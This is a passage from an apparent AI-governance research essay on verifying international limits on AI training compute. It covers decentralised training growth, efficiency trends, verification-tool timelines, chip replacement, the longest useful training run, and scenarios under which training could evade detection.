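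Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their current size, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. It based this on two comparisons. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI site big enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

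Those years don't match the growth rate. At 20-fold a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. This correction strengthens the main conclusion, because after 2.8 years the networks would have no more room to expand and frontier runs would still be about 20 times larger than theirs.

Runs since then have fallen well short of the trend. Epoch AI's highest figure for the earlier runs was 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so 20-fold growth would have led to a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. The largest published so far, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap is still about 1,000-fold. If the compute used for frontier models has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now closer to 5,000-fold.

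One year is a short time to judge the trend, and a single large run could restore it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported plans for such a run in April, on the network that had trained Covenant-72B and recently gone through a governance crisis. No finished model seems to have appeared.

Decentralised models trail frontier models by less in ability than in computation. If frontier training computation grows fivefold a year, a 1,000-fold gap represents more than four years of progress. Yet Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, only two or three years earlier. Decentralised developers benefit from better training methods and data just as large companies do.

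### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A limit on training becomes harder to maintain when an ability that once required a huge training run becomes cheap. This trend is best measured in the price of using a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The rate of decline was 75-fold a year when a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold a year.

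Neither study measures the cost of training. Prices also reflect profit margins, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The 13-fold figure is therefore the wrong quantity for predicting when a training threshold will become outdated.

The relevant figure is how quickly the training computation needed for a given ability falls. Rahman uses an estimate of threefold a year, as do Scher and Thiergart. In a February 2026 analysis, Epoch AI says the true rate could be tenfold a year or more, and that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. Epoch also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on the least computation any model had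 needed to reach each level of ability, and uses subjective weights to calculate the average.

The table shows how long it would take for the compute required for an ability to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, to each of two lower thresholds. The bottom row uses the 50% annual improvement that Rahman assumes would occur under a strict international agreement.

| Efficiency gain per year | Down to 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | Down to 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed ban) |
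|---|---|---|
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

All of these estimates come from general benchmarks, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same trend. Efficiency gains could also speed up if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves, as Scher and Thiergart warn. The same systems could help design verification tools, but installed hardware would still be slow to replace.

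### How long verification tools take

The available estimates for verification tools are expert guesses about things nobody has yet built:

| Tool | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A guard device fitted to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Operating licences built into chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread (Ansari) |
| Proof of concept for zero-knowledge training proofs | About 3 years (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
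| A full system for verifying rules on data centres | About 5 years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

Power sensors need less development but more testing. No one has published a trial of training detection at a large working data centre, and a trial would need an operator willing to tell the researchers what its chips were doing. It would be convenient to install the meters during construction, but sites due to open in 2028 are already being built, so a programme that started today would have to retrofit many of them.

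Verifiers get some warning of new number formats. Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to come into widespread use. That should be long enough to write exact arithmetic for a new format or measure its normal rounding differences, provided someone starts when the first chips that support it appear.

Rules can change faster than hardware, but often they don't. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips took effect without any new chip feature. But the EU still has the 10²⁵ threshold it adopted in 2024, although frontier training computation grows 25-fold in two years at the current rate. A rule can also end before anyone has built the tools to enforce it. The American order that required reports on large clusters lasted 15 months.

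### Replacing the chips in use

Suppose governments decide at the end of 2026 that AI chips must have a new security feature. Assume that it takes three years to design, that every chip sold from the end of 2029 has it, that nobody can add it to older chips, and that no chips are scrapped. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the total ever sold grows at the same rate. The share of computing power without the feature, m years after it goes on sale, is then

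1 / 2.5ᵐ.

After two years this is 1 / 6.25, or 16%. The table adds two less favourable cases. In one, sales stop growing when the feature arrives. In the other, sales keep growing but 10% of new computing power comes from makers who never adopt the feature.

| End of | Sales keep growing | Sales level off | 10% never adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2030 | 40% | 52% | 46% |
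| 2031 | 16% | 35% | 24% |
| 2032 | 6% | 27% | 16% |
| 2034 | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| 2036 | 0.2% | 13% | 10% |

Rapid growth helps the verifier here because new chips soon make up most of the total. An agreement that held back chip production would leave old chips as a large share of the total for much longer.

How long chips last matters mainly if sales level off. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years. Goedecke cites evidence that they last much longer. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still fully in use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Fortune (2025) reports that analysts also expect demand for inference to keep older chips in use. If every chip stopped working after three years, the only chips without the feature at the end of 2032 would come from makers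 that had refused to adopt it. But a chip that is no longer worth running in a large data centre may still work, and its owner can sell it.

Even a small share of the world's AI chips can do a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. One per cent of these, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in a month, which is 200 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

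### How long a training run is worth continuing

An operator with few chips can compensate by training for longer, but only up to a point. Rahman uses a limit from earlier work by Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I).

T is the longest useful training time, measured in years. The three rates are for hardware improvement, software improvement and spending growth, each expressed as the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor.

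The formula follows from a trade-off. A run that must finish on a certain date can last longer only by starting earlier, with older chips, older methods and a smaller budget. If g is the sum of the three rates, the value of the run is proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. An operator that wants a fixed capability as early as possible gets the same answer: if the run would take longer than 1/g, it is quicker to wait for better technology and start later.

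Rahman works out two cases:

| | Hardware | Software | Spending | Sum of logarithms | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's growth | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25 = 2.67 | 4.5 months |
| Under a strict agreement | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03 = 0.49 | 740 days |

At today's rates, a nine-month run would achieve about 26% less than a 4.5-month run that finished on the same day. Using Epoch AI's newer figure for chips, 1.49, changes the 4.5 months to 4.4. Spending has a larger effect. If it stopped growing while chips kept improving 1.49-fold a year and software threefold, the limit would rise to eight months, even without an agreement. The formula also assumes that the operator can't upgrade during the run. Asynchronous methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can combine different generations of chip, so an operator might be able to add newer ones partway through and continue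 for longer.

Slower progress therefore gives an evader more time. Over 740 days, an operator can do the same amount of computation with less than a fifth of the chips it would need in 4.5 months, so it has fewer sites to equip and less spending to explain.

A longer run also gives inspectors more time, but whether that makes it easier to catch depends on how they would find it. If each site has the same small chance of being discovered each month, using a fifth as many sites for five times as long leaves the overall chance of discovery about the same. But each extra month gives people who know about the whole project another chance to report it, regardless of the number of sites. Rahman expects some evaders to choose long runs anyway, especially those training the most capable models.

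The larger benefit to verification is that tools have time to catch up. Designing a chip takes three years, which is as long as eight training runs at today's limit but only one and a half under the agreement.

### If frontier training stays on giant campuses

Epoch AI's list of sites supports this outcome until at least 2028. Its forecast that frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient data centres, also supports it. A single site can also support much larger runs. At 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 10²⁸ operations in 4.5 months, roughly 20 times the estimate for Grok 4.

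The clearest sign would be that the largest training runs still use no more computation than the largest single site could perform in the useful training time. Two other signs would be that new record-sized campuses open on schedule in late 2027 and 2028, and that a few owners still hold most chips. Five companies now hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count.

The sites would be easy to find, so the first assumption to weaken would be that training produces a recognisable pattern of power use. Equipment that steadies the load for the grid also hides that pattern. A verifier could track how many new sites install this equipment, and would need sensors closer to the chips before it became standard.

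### If it spreads over linked campuses

Companies have a reason to link their sites because frontier training runs are growing faster than the largest site. The compute used in frontier runs has grown fivefold a year, while the largest site has grown only 3.3-fold. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fivefold annual growth would reach Colossus 2's limit of 10²⁸ FLOP in a little under two years. Developers could delay reaching that limit with longer runs or narrower number formats, but they would eventually need either bigger sites or several sites working together.

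Rahman cites a study that found it feasible to spread a training run across distant data centres, with an example of 23 large sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI says developers rarely join several campuses into one cluster today and have demonstrated it only below frontier scale. Nobody has published a forecast of when asynchronous training will become standard for such runs.

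A run too large for any single site would be strong evidence of the change. Earlier signs would include new high-capacity cables between one company's campuses, published asynchronous runs far larger than Google's 12-billion-parameter test, and models each trained on several generations of chips. The cables alone would not be conclusive, because companies also use them for inference and conventional synchronous training.

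Asynchronous training across several campuses would first weaken the assumption that a verifier who repeats a computation gets nearly the same result. To replay an asynchronous run, the verifier needs a log of the run's events and independent evidence that the log is accurate, and no one has tested a way to provide that evidence. A single campus can also train asynchronously, so verifiers should track how models are trained as well as where.

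### If dangerous capability becomes affordable at small sites

This could happen while frontier training stays on giant campuses, because it involves abilities that frontier models have already surpassed. The timing depends mostly on the disputed rate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the proposed ban's threshold in two to four years. In the replacement example, a new chip feature would not go on sale for three years, and 16% of computing power would still lack it after five. If efficiency grows only 50% a year, the same ability would take more than 11 years to fit under the threshold, and the feature could arrive well before then.

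The most useful indicator would be the least training compute used for any model that passes a fixed test of a dangerous ability, remeasured every few months. A decentralised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, would show that volunteer networks had passed the ban's threshold. A run above 10²⁵ FLOP would put them back near Epoch AI's growth trend. The price of second-hand A100s and H100s also matters, because Rahman's cheapest small-site configurations rely on older chips.

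The assumption that large training runs need large, visible sites would fail first. Better chips would make the sites harder to find even if training needed just as many operations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, comparable to 5,500 American homes, and that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 0.6 megawatts after five years. If small models became dangerous to run as well as to train, even personal computers might matter, and proposals based on data centres would not cover them.

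Scher and Thiergart also point out that efficiency gains that spread widely help operators with many chips as well as those with few, so the most capable models should still come from the largest users of computation. This helps verifiers, because a rule aimed only at the most advanced systems could keep its focus on large operators. But a rule meant to prevent anyone from gaining a particular AI capability would have to cover smaller and smaller operators each year.
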